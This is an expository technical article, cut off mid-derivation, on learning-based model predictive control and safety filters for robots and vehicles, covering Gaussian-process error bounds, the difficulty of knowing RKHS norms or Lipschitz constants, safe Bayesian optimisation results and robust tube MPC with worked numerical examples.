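# Learning-based model predictive control and safety filters with learned dynamics

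## Control with a learned model: plans, constraints and safety filters

Learning-based control uses data to build or improve the controller of a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. One common approach fits a learned dynamics model, which predicts the system's next state from its current state and action, and then chooses actions by their predicted results. Physical systems have constraints, such as a car's need to stay on the road and the maximum force of its brakes. Where the model is wrong, an action that satisfies the constraints in the prediction can violate them in reality.

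Engineers have two main ways to keep a system within its constraints when they control it with a learned model. Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, applies the first action, and plans again. A safety filter checks each action proposed by another controller and changes it only when it would risk violating a constraint. In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues (2020) found that most research on combining MPC with learning used recorded data to improve the prediction model. They also describe work that uses MPC to make machine-learned controllers satisfy constraints.

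### The system and its uncertainty

Write $x_k$ for the state at time step $k$ (for a car, its position and velocity) and $u_k$ for the action (how hard it brakes or accelerates). The state evolves as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + g(x_k,u_k) + w_k .$$

Here $f$ is the part of the dynamics that engineers know in advance, usually from physics, $g$ is an unknown residual that they have to learn from data, and $w_k$ is noise. If they know nothing in advance, $f$ is zero and they have to learn all of the dynamics from data. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) also splits the dynamics into a prior part and an uncertain part, and allows the same split for the task and the constraints. The constraints are $x_k \in \mathcal{X}$ for states and $u_k \in \mathcal{U}$ for actions. A controller can respect the limits on actions exactly because it chooses the actions, but keeping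 the state in $\mathcal{X}$ depends on how the system moves, which the controller has to predict with the model.

The prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The learned residual may differ from the true $g$ because the data were too few or did not cover the relevant conditions. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. The other reason is the noise $w_k$, which is randomness in the system itself. This aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more data.

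*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car to show why it matters whether more data can reduce a model's uncertainty. The car had to keep to a speed limit while driving over terrain whose height profile it learned from measurements, with none from one stretch. When the planner ignored the model's uncertainty, the car exceeded the limit. A margin of two standard deviations below the limit reduced the violations but made the car worse at its task. Adding measurements from the missing stretch shrank the model's uncertainty, and the same two-standard-deviation margin then reduced performance less, with no violations. The extra data would not have helped if the uncertainty had come from gusts of wind.

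Whether an effect counts as model error or noise depends on what the state includes. If a car model leaves out tyre temperature, the same modelled state and action can lead to different outcomes, and the difference will look like noise. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a single true function of the modelled state may not exist, and they combine wind, motor wear and modelling error into one disturbance variable. This is convenient, but it hides the fact that an error in the learned residual repeats each time the system returns to the same state and action, whereas noise usually takes a new value at every step.

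### One cycle of model predictive control

At each time step an MPC controller does the following.

1. It measures or estimates the current state.
2. It searches for a sequence of $N$ actions, where $N$ is the horizon, that minimises a cost such as distance from the target plus energy used. The model predicts the state after each action, and every predicted state and action has to satisfy the constraints.
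3. It applies the first action of the best sequence it finds.
4. At the next step it measures again and solves the problem anew, often with the rest of the old plan as a starting guess.

Robots may replan tens or hundreds of times a second, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Because each plan starts from a fresh measurement, errors in earlier predictions do not simply accumulate. But replanning does not correct the model. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a persistent load that repeatedly pushes the actual motion away from the prediction. Such errors matter most when the plan runs close to a constraint, as the optimal plan often does.

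### Why satisfying a constraint now is not enough

A car driving towards a wall at speed $v$, with a maximum braking deceleration of $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Lee uses a speed of 1 m/s and a deceleration of 2 m/s², which give a stopping distance of 0.25 m. If the car is 0.15 m from the wall at that speed, it still satisfies the constraint of not hitting the wall, but it can no longer stop in time.

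A planner with too short a horizon will drive the car into this position. Let the horizon be 0.1 seconds and the distance 0.30 m. Holding the speed takes the car to 0.20 m without breaking a constraint, so the planner accepts that plan. From 0.20 m it again finds a plan that avoids a collision for the next 0.1 seconds. But the car is already too close to brake in time, and a few steps later the planning problem has no solution.

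The controller needs a safe set (or invariant set), which is a set of states inside the constraints from which some controller can keep the system in the set forever. Ignoring noise, $\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ is safe if for every $x \in \mathcal{S}$ there is an allowed action that leads to a state in $\mathcal{S}$. For a car approaching a wall at distance $p$, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) derives the largest safe set by hand as the states with $p \ge v^2/(2a)$. Finding the largest safe set takes heavy computation for robots with more state variables and irregular obstacles.

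The formula also shows how model error can make unsafe states appear safe. If the model assumes a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the car needs 0.33 m to stop instead of the predicted 0.25 m. The calculation then wrongly classifies every state between 0.25 and 0.33 m as safe.

Some safe set is nearly always easy to find. A robot that stands still in a static environment will not collide with anything, although, as Hsu and colleagues remark, it may not satisfy its buyer. MPC uses such small sets by requiring the last state of every plan to lie in a terminal set, a safe region simple enough for the engineer to verify beforehand, such as "at rest, clear of the wall". A backup controller, here "keep the brakes on", holds the system there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) also requires the backup controller to bring the system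 into the terminal set from a surrounding region, within a fixed time and without breaking a constraint on the way. If the backup is full braking, the horizon has to exceed the stopping time, as *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes. The car above takes half a second to stop, so the horizon of 0.1 seconds was too short.

The terminal set gives MPC recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Dropping the action just executed from the current plan and appending one action of the backup controller gives a valid plan for the next step. The remaining actions already satisfied the constraints, and the backup controller keeps the final state in the terminal set. The optimiser then finds a plan at least as good as this one.

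As Lee acknowledges, this argument requires an exact model. The shifted plan is valid because the next state is the predicted one. With a learned model, the system reaches a slightly different state, so the shifted actions produce a slightly different trajectory, which may violate a constraint or end outside the terminal set. Much of robust predictive control consists of ways to make the argument hold despite these prediction errors.

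### Safety in the planner or in a filter

MPC handles the task and the constraints in one optimisation problem, while a safety filter enforces the constraints on actions proposed by a separate controller or a person. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues emphasise in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that these actions can come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human with a joystick. The filter lets an action through if the system can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it, ideally with the nearest action that meets this condition.

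In principle, this separation does not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter would override only actions that might take the system out of its largest safe set. A designer could then optimise the controller behind such a filter without a safety constraint and still reach the best performance of any safe controller. However, the largest safe set is rarely available. The standard method computes it on a grid of states, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Practical filters use smaller sets or approximations, and a smaller set makes the filter block some harmless actions.

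Wabersich and colleagues demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod that has to stay within 0.3 radians of upright. The motor can exert at most 3 N·m. Their simplest filter passes every command within the torque limit while the state is inside an ellipse around the upright position, and switches to a stabilising controller at the edge. They tested it with commands that alternated between full torque in each direction. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but the torque chattered, and the ellipse covered only a small part of the allowed region. The motor's torque limit explains some of this gap, because gravity exerts almost 6 N·m at 0.3 radians, about twice what the motor can hold, which makes some of the allowed states unsafe under any controller.

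Relying on a backup controller also makes a filter more cautious. Kim and colleagues observe that such filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the original controller would have stayed safe. For example, if a car is about to steer round an obstacle but can no longer stop in time, a filter with a braking backup will step in, even though the steering would have worked.

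In a planner, the constraint shapes the whole trajectory, so the car can slow down early. If a controller ignores the constraint and relies on a filter, the filter may have to intervene late and make a large correction. Model error affects both approaches about equally, because a filter also has to predict where an action will lead.

### Average costs and probabilities

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward, often puts safety into the training objective instead. The designer assigns a cost $c$ to unsafe events and trains the controller under the condition

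$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d .$$

If each collision costs 1 and $d$ is 0.1, a controller meets the condition whether it collides once in every ten runs or drives 99 clean runs and collides ten times in the hundredth. The condition does not check individual actions as the controller takes them, so Brunke and colleagues place it at the lowest of their three levels of safety, below constraints that hold with a stated probability and constraints that always hold.

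A constraint on expected cost is lax more because of what the cost counts than because it uses an average. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) count only the first violation in each run. The expected sum then equals the probability that a run contains any violation, so the condition becomes a chance constraint.

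A chance constraint must hold with at least a stated probability, either at each step or over the whole run. The per-step version requires $P(x_k \in \mathcal{X}) \ge 1-\delta$ for each $k$ separately, while the joint version requires $P(x_k \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for all } k) \ge 1-\delta$. The per-step version can be much weaker for the same $\delta$. If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has no violations with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is below one in 20,000.

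Independence is a doubtful assumption for a learned model, because an error in the residual persists. A 99% chance of safety at each step could mean 99% for the whole run if the violations all fall in the same few runs, but the joint probability could drop to zero if they fall in different runs. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot motion, takes the largest violation along each sampled trajectory because ignoring correlation over time can put the joint probability too high or too low. A cruder remedy is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To be 99% safe over 100 steps, it is enough to allow each step a risk of 0.01%. This holds whatever the correlations, but it can make the controller much more cautious than necessary.

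MPC adds another difficulty because the constraint applies to each plan, but the controller executes only the first action of each plan, so the actual run is made up of actions from many plans. Cordiano and colleagues point out that the violation probability of the actual run is hard to assess even when every plan meets its joint chance constraint. A correct joint constraint also does not always produce the behaviour its designer intended. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) finds that the cost-optimal controller may use up the permitted risk, steering into a violation in some runs because that lowers the average cost.

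### Models that come with an uncertainty estimate

Margins and probabilities both require a measure of how wrong the model may be at a given state and action. Most of these measures come from two classes of model.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a regression method that returns a mean and a standard deviation for the unknown function at every input. The engineer picks a kernel $\kappa(z,z')$, which sets how closely the values of $g$ at two inputs $z$ and $z'$ (each a state with an action) should resemble each other. The method then treats all values of $g$ as jointly Gaussian and conditions on the data. For measurements $y$ with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the result is

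$$\mu(z) = k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - k_z^\top (K+\sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} k_z ,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points and $k_z$ those between the data and the new input. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from them. The measured values $y$ do not appear in the formula for $\sigma^2$. Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the data lie, so it will not widen if the function turns out rougher than the kernel implies. In their terrain example Schoellig and colleagues show that badly chosen kernel parameters can lead to predictions that are both biased and overconfident. Computing time is a practical limit too, as it typically grows with the cube of the number of data points.

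A neural-network ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Disagreement between their predictions indicates that the data don't determine the answer, so the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Each network can also output a variance to represent the noise. Ensembles can handle far larger data sets than GPs can. However, networks with the same architecture and data can all make the same mistake, and Schoellig and colleagues consider reliable uncertainty estimation for neural networks a problem that still has no easy solution. Controllers nevertheless use these estimates. For example, the filter in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the system in the region where the learned model's uncertainty is sufficiently low.

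A standard deviation or a spread of predictions does not bound the error. To derive a guarantee from either, a method has to assume something about how far the true residual can lie from the learned one, and that assumption is the first thing to examine. Hsu and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that safety guarantees promise too much, describing a guarantee as a statement of the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not occur.

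The braking car shows how different such conditions can be. An engineer who assumes that the deceleration never falls below 1.5 m/s² will keep 0.33 m from the wall at 1 m/s. One who assumes that it is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, and accepts a 1% risk, will keep almost the same distance. A third might record 99 stops from that speed and use the longest stopping distance. The next stop will exceed it with probability at most 1% if it happens under the same circumstances as the other 99. On a wet road where the car manages only 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 m, so the first two distances are too short, and the third is also too short if all the recorded stops were on dry roads.

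## How model error is bounded, and what the bounds assume

A bound on the model's error has to cover every state and action the controller might plan with, including unmeasured ones. Functions that agree at every measured point can differ by any amount elsewhere, so the bound has to assume a limit on how strongly the unknown residual $g$ can vary. Common bounds assume a limit on either its norm in a function space or its slope.

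### From measurements to an interval

An engineer gets data on the residual by recording what the system did and subtracting what the known model predicted:

$$y_k = x_{k+1} - f(x_k,u_k) = g(z_k) + w_k, \qquad z_k = (x_k,u_k).$$

If the state has several components, each has its own residual. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) fits a separate GP to each residual.

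A single measurement is enough to see how a GP turns data into uncertainty. Take the squared-exponential kernel $\kappa(z,z') = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs in units of the length-scale, and a noise variance of 0.01. With one measurement $y_1$ at $z_1$, the matrix $K$ is just the number 1, and the GP's mean and variance reduce to

$$\mu(z) = \frac{\kappa(z,z_1)}{1.01}\, y_1, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = 1 - \frac{\kappa(z,z_1)^2}{1.01}.$$

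At $z_1$ the kernel equals 1, so $\sigma^2 = 1 - 1/1.01 \approx 0.0099$ and $\sigma \approx 0.10$, about the same as the noise. One length-scale away, $\kappa = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$ and $\sigma \approx 0.80$. At two length-scales $\sigma$ is 0.99, almost its value of 1 without any data. The measurement is therefore informative over roughly one length-scale, a distance that comes from the choice of kernel.

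An error bound multiplies this standard deviation by a confidence multiplier $\beta$:

$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z).$$

The plausible dynamics are the functions that stay inside this band for every $z$, and a robust controller has to satisfy the constraints for all of them. For a planned state and action, the next state lies within $\beta\sigma(z)$ of $f(z)+\mu(z)$, plus noise. When the state has several components, each has its own bound. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, multiply the probabilities of these bounds to get the probability that all of them hold, assuming that the noise is independent across components. Six bounds that each hold with probability 99% then all hold with probability about 94%.

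New data can produce a band that extends outside the old one, because the mean moves and $\beta$ can grow while $\sigma$ shrinks. But if the bound holds jointly for all the data sets, $g$ lies in every band, so the controller can use their intersection, as Dubied and colleagues do.

### The multiplier and its assumptions

In the Bayesian reading of a GP, $g$ is a random draw from the prior, and its value at any one input lies within two standard deviations of the mean with probability about 95%. This is too weak for a safety guarantee because a planner searches over many inputs and may pick one where $g$ lies outside that range. The probability also treats the system as a random draw, but a controller faces one fixed system.

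The usual guarantee treats $g$ as fixed and limits its complexity. Each kernel has its own function space, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), built from weighted sums of kernel functions. The norm of such a sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\,\kappa(\cdot,z_i)\Big\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(z_i,z_j)} .$$

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1 under the squared-exponential kernel. Faster changes require a larger norm. A function that goes from $+1$ to $-1$ within one length-scale has a norm of at least 2.3, and one that does so within a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 20.

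The Bayesian and RKHS interpretations use the same formulas but assume different kinds of functions. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that the GP's mean belongs to the RKHS, but a function drawn at random from the GP prior lies outside it with probability one, and so has no finite RKHS norm to bound.

Let $B$ be a known upper limit on the norm of $g$. For a noise variance $\sigma_w^2$ of at most 1 in the GP formulas, the bound that Dubied and colleagues use has the multiplier

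$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_w}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I + \frac{K_n}{\sigma_w^2}\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

after $n$ measurements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error stays below $\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ for all inputs $z$ and all $n$ at once. The probability refers to the noise in the data. The determinant grows as the data accumulate, and $R$ describes the size of the noise. Koller and colleagues use an older formula, which replaces the determinant with the largest amount of information that $n$ measurements could provide about $g$, a quantity that is harder to compute.

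The theorem applies only if $g$ belongs to the kernel's function space. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that this depends on the length-scale as well as the family of kernels, since a function can belong to the space for one length-scale and not for another. Engineers usually choose the length-scale by maximising the likelihood of the data, but Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation can end in a poor local solution.

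The noise must be sub-Gaussian with a known constant $R$, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. This covers Gaussian noise and any bounded noise with zero mean. The mean must be zero given everything that happened before, so the data may come from the controller's own run, but a slowly drifting disturbance violates this assumption.

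The norm bound $B$ has the largest effect. In the one-measurement example, let $R = \sigma_w = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $B = 10$. The square root is 3.7, so $\beta$ is 13.7. The error bound is 1.4 at the data point and 10.9 one length-scale away. The second bound is useless because a norm of at most 10 already implies $|g| \le 10$ everywhere under this kernel. More data would shrink $\sigma$, but $\beta$ never falls below $B$.

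### Bounds for noise with a known limit

If the noise never exceeds a known size $E$, the kernel bound no longer needs a probability. The GP's mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\mu(z) = \sum_i a_i(z)\,y_i$. Even with perfect measurements this sum could miss $g(z)$, but by no more than $B\sigma(z)$. The noise can shift the sum by at most $E$ times the total size of the weights. Together,

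$$|g(z)-\mu(z)| \le B\,\sigma(z) + E\sum_i |a_i(z)| .$$

The noise can follow any pattern within its limit, including a constant offset. This suits effects that a car model leaves out, such as tyre temperature, if the engineer can bound their size. However, repeated measurements at one point cannot reduce the noise term below about $E$, because all the errors might have the same sign. Under sub-Gaussian noise, the errors would gradually average out.

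For data without noise, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) give a tighter version in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*:

$$|g(z)-s(z)| \le P(z)\sqrt{B^2-\|s\|^2} .$$

Here $s$ is the function of smallest norm that passes through the data, and $P(z)$ is the GP's standard deviation with the noise set to zero. If the norm of $s$ is close to $B$, $g$ cannot differ much from $s$. Both deterministic bounds remove the probability but still need $B$, which is the hardest assumption.

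A Lipschitz constant $L$ is an upper limit on the slope of $g$. Combined with bounded noise, it gives an interval without a kernel:

$$\max_i\big(y_i - E - L\,d(z,z_i)\big) \le g(z) \le \min_i\big(y_i + E + L\,d(z,z_i)\big),$$

where $d(z,z_i)$ is the distance between the inputs. Each measurement contributes a cone that widens with distance, and the true value lies inside all the cones.

A slope limit is easier to interpret than a norm limit, but it constrains the function much less. Suppose two noise-free measurements with equal values lie a tenth of a length-scale apart. Under the squared-exponential kernel, a function of norm at most 10 has a slope of at most 10 per length-scale. Halfway between the measurements, the slope limit allows an error of 0.5, while the norm limit allows only 0.018. The norm limit is tighter because it also restricts how quickly the slope can change, which rules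 out a sharp peak between the measurements. A controller that relies only on the slope limit $L$ therefore needs much denser data for the same accuracy, and such data is hard to collect when the input combines many state variables and actions.

### Fixed multipliers in practice

Koller and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that the true residual lies within $\beta\sigma$ of the mean at a finite number of inputs in each time step, jointly over the whole operating time with high probability. They show that a norm bound is one way to satisfy this assumption. Fiedler and colleagues found that all the implementations they knew of in this line of work, including Koller and colleagues', used a heuristic value for $\beta$ instead of computing it from such a bound, commonly a constant of 2, 3 or 4.

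Dubied and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3.0 in their experiment with a simulated quadrotor, where the residual is the extra lift near the ground. Their method also needs a range for the derivative of $g$, which they obtained by finding the largest partial derivatives of the true function. An engineer with a real quadrotor does not have the true function. The experiment therefore tests how well the controller works when the assumptions hold, but does not show how to establish them.

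The formula rules out such small constants in many settings. If $\sigma_w$ equals $R$ and the bound is to hold with probability 99%, the square root is at least $\sqrt{2\ln 100} \approx 3.03$ before adding the norm or any data, so neither 2 nor 3.0 can come from the theorem, whatever the function. A band with $\beta = 3$ may still hold, because the theorem covers the worst function within the norm bound and the actual one may be far from the worst. Scampicchio and colleagues consider a carefully chosen heuristic value very useful in practice. But once the engineer picks $\beta$ by judgement, the band is an empirical claim about one system and needs checking on data not used to build the model, as in conformal prediction.

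Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the band with $\beta = 2$ fails. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from $-2$ to 2, and for each one drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. They gave the GP the correct kernel and length-scale. On average, the function left the band at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the failures were concentrated in some of the functions, for which the band failed on most data sets. The test was severe in that all the measurements came from between 0 and 1, so most of the interval had no data and the band there depended almost entirely on the prior.

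To see whether such failures cause unsafe actions, Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trial and error. SafeOpt starts from a few settings known to be safe. It then tries only settings whose performance, according to the lower edge of the GP's band and a Lipschitz constant, stays above a safety threshold. SafeOpt is a clean test of the error bound because it does not plan over time. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, with $\delta = 0.01$ for the versions that computed $\beta$ from a norm bound.

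| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

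The theorem guarantees 99% safety for each function separately, but with the norm bound of 2.5, 13.4% of runs on the worst function were unsafe, even though the rate across all runs was only 0.9%. An engineer has one system and cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one. Cautious bounds also kept the algorithm from starting in almost a third of runs even with the correct norm, and in more than two thirds with twice that norm.

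The length-scale also matters. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length-scale four times too long, SafeOpt violated the threshold even though it computed $\beta$ from the formula.

### Why the norm is hard to know

These results matter more if engineers cannot work out a reasonable norm bound in advance. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that this is currently the case, because nobody can reliably derive the bound $B$ from established engineering knowledge. They accept that assuming $g$ belongs to the function space is harmless in most cases.

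In the longer 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing the norm. For some kernels, it is a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies. This indicates which functions have large norms, but not how to turn knowledge about, say, a motor into a value of $B$. Other expressions use the function's exact values at finitely many points, but these give lower bounds on the norm, and a safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

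The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues calculate it for $\sin(2\pi x)$ between $-1$ and 1 under three Matérn kernels, each assuming a different degree of smoothness, and get 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. Even an engineer who knew the exact shape of the residual would have to choose a kernel and calculate the norm to tell whether $B = 10$ was large enough.

Choosing a very large $B$ does not solve the problem. Without a sense of scale, nobody can tell what counts as "very large", and the table shows how quickly an overestimate prevents the algorithm from doing anything. The engineer also cannot tune $B$ by trial and error when a single failure could destroy the machine.

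Dubied and colleagues suggest estimating a lower limit on the norm from data and adding a margin. This is practical, but the size of the margin is again a judgement.

### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is to take the norm out of the safety check. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), considers a setting $z$ safe if some earlier measurement $y_i$ satisfies

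$$y_i - E - L\,d(z,z_i) \ge h ,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. The GP only helps decide which of the safe settings to try next. A wrong kernel, length-scale or $\beta$ can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are valid, the guarantee holds with certainty.

LoSBO, in the last row of the table, had no violations and the best final performance. The researchers calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO too relied on information that an engineer would lack. The comparison is fair because they gave SafeOpt the same constant, and gave one version of it the correct norm as well, but the result does not show that a usable $L$ is easy to find. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee about how much of the safe region the algorithm will eventually explore.

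The new assumptions are known limits on the slope, given by the Lipschitz constant $L$, and on the noise. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that both limits are usually unknown and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that data cannot establish $L$, because the measurements needed to estimate it would already have to be safe, but they argue that a slope has a physical meaning. An engineer may know from physics or a detailed simulation how quickly a drone's lift can change with height, and can at least debate the figure with colleagues. This argument seems right for residuals with a clear physical source, but less convincing for those that combine several unknown effects. Near a contact or collision, the slope may also be so large that the bound becomes useless.

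### Estimating the norm from data

The other reply is to keep the kernel bound and try to learn $B$ from data. Exact values of $g$ give a lower limit on its norm, because $g$ cannot have a smaller norm than the smallest-norm function through those values. This limit rises towards the true norm as measurements accumulate, but the remaining gap is unknown because a rise or dip in $g$ between the measured points could add any amount to the norm. Every upper estimate therefore needs an assumption about how $g$ behaves where it has not been measured.

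*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses random functions to estimate an upper limit on the norm. A neural network first proposes a value. The algorithm then generates random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, computes their norms, and, if necessary, raises the proposed value until it exceeds their average plus a statistical margin for the error from using finitely many functions. The result is an upper limit that holds with a stated probability, provided that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions. Whether this condition holds depends on how the algorithm draws the functions. If it draws smooth functions while the real one is rough, the estimate will be too low.

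Tokmak and colleagues (2025) use a ranking instead of an average. They generate 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm, and take a value near the top of the list as the estimate. This works only if the true norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. They acknowledge that this assumption places a prior on the unknown function and so reintroduces much of the Bayesian setting. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in two cases, well within the permitted rate. But they built the test functions from random coefficients and centres, much like the random functions the method generates, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a residual from a real machine.

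The estimate also weakens the final guarantee. With the paper's settings, the norm limit holds with probability 90% and the error band with 99%, so the guarantee that both hold is 89%, and the 90% itself holds with 99% confidence. However, in an example where the true norm was 5, the new method found the best setting without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1, and when it assumed 25 it did not find the best setting in the available number of trials. On a real rotary pendulum, the new method improved a balancing controller over 30 iterations, again without an unsafe trial.

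Part of this improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around the data. A single norm for the whole domain has to cover the places where the function is roughest, even if the controller never goes near them, and these are often where the system is unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by $a$ at each step. The state slowly shrinks at $a = 0.9999$ and grows without limit at $a = 1.0001$, so a tiny change in $a$ has a large effect on performance.

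Wenzel and colleagues extrapolate instead of using random functions. They sample the function on finer and finer grids, compute the norm of the simplest function through each set of points, and fit a curve to these norms to estimate their limit. Theory predicts the shape of this curve if the function is somewhat smoother than its function space requires. A second version sums the remaining increases as a geometric series to get an upper estimate. In 15 of the 16 test cases where the true norm was known, the upper estimate was at least as large as the true norm. In the other case, it was too low by less than 0.002%.

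These estimates are far more accurate than those based on random functions, but they require noise-free samples that cover the whole domain densely and are safe to collect. The grids had up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The theory covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the popular squared-exponential kernel. In their control example, Wenzel and colleagues estimated the norm of the input-to-action map of an MPC controller for a chemical reactor. A computer can evaluate that map exactly at any state without running the reactor. The residual of a physical system cannot be sampled this way, because every measurement is noisy and the grid may include states the controller has to avoid.

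## Robust predictive control with tubes around the planned trajectory

An error bound applies to a single step, but in a multi-step plan, every step after the first starts from a state that earlier errors have shifted. Robust MPC handles this by computing a tube, a sequence of sets around the planned trajectory meant to contain the true one. If the one-step bound holds and the whole tube satisfies the constraints, the true trajectory satisfies them too.

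### Building a tube

Take a system with one state and one action,

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + d_k, \qquad |d_k| \le 0.05,$$

with the constraints $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 0.5$. The model is $1.2x+u$, and $d_k$ is everything it gets wrong, including noise. Because of the factor 1.2, the state drifts away from zero unless the controller acts.

The controller first plans a nominal trajectory $z_0, z_1, \dots$ with actions $v_0, v_1, \dots$, as if the error were zero. The plan starts at the measured state, so $z_0 = x_k$. If the controller then applied the planned actions unchanged, the gap between the true and the planned state would grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and gain up to 0.05 of new error. The largest possible gap after $i$ steps, $r_i$, is the radius of the tube:

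$$r_{i+1} = 1.2\,r_i + 0.05, \qquad r_0 = 0 .$$

It reaches 1.04 after nine steps and 1.30 after ten. The allowed region extends only 1 to either side of zero, so no plan of nine or more steps could guarantee that the constraint is satisfied.

This overstates the danger, because the controller will measure the state at every step and can correct it. The tube should therefore include a feedback rule such as

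$$u = v_i - 0.7\,(x - z_i).$$

Each step now multiplies the gap by $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$ before adding the new error, and the radius stays below 0.10.

Constraint tightening then leaves room for the tube. The planned state must stay within $1 - r_i$ of zero, and the planned action within $0.5 - 0.7\,r_i$, since the correction can change the action by up to $0.7\,r_i$.

| Steps ahead | Radius without feedback | Radius with feedback | Limit on planned state | Limit on planned action |
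|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.448 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.097 | 0.903 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.0999 | 0.900 | 0.430 |

Feedback cannot compensate for a very inaccurate model. If the error bound were 0.36 instead of 0.05, the corrections alone could require the full range of actions after seven steps, and the planning problem would have no solution for longer horizons.

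The plan also needs a terminal set. Let the backup controller be $u = -0.7x$, which respects the action limit as long as $|x| \le 0.71$, and take this interval as the terminal set. From any state in it, the next state is at most $0.5 \times 0.71 + 0.05 \approx 0.41$ from zero, so the system stays in the set despite the error. The last planned state must lie inside the set, at least the tube's radius from its boundary, which for a ten-step plan means within 0.61 of zero.

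With more state variables, the engineer also has to choose a shape for the tube's cross-sections, such as a box or an ellipsoid. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) points out that this choice largely determines how a method trades computing effort against caution. A simple shape takes little computation but includes states the system cannot reach.

### Why the next planning problem has a solution

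With an exact model, the controller could shift the old plan by one step and append a backup action. With model error, the system arrives at $x_{k+1} = z_1 + d$ instead of $z_1$. The new plan has to start there, but the feedback rule steers it back towards the old one:

$$z'_i = z_{i+1} + 0.5^i d, \qquad v'_i = v_{i+1} - 0.7 \times 0.5^i d .$$

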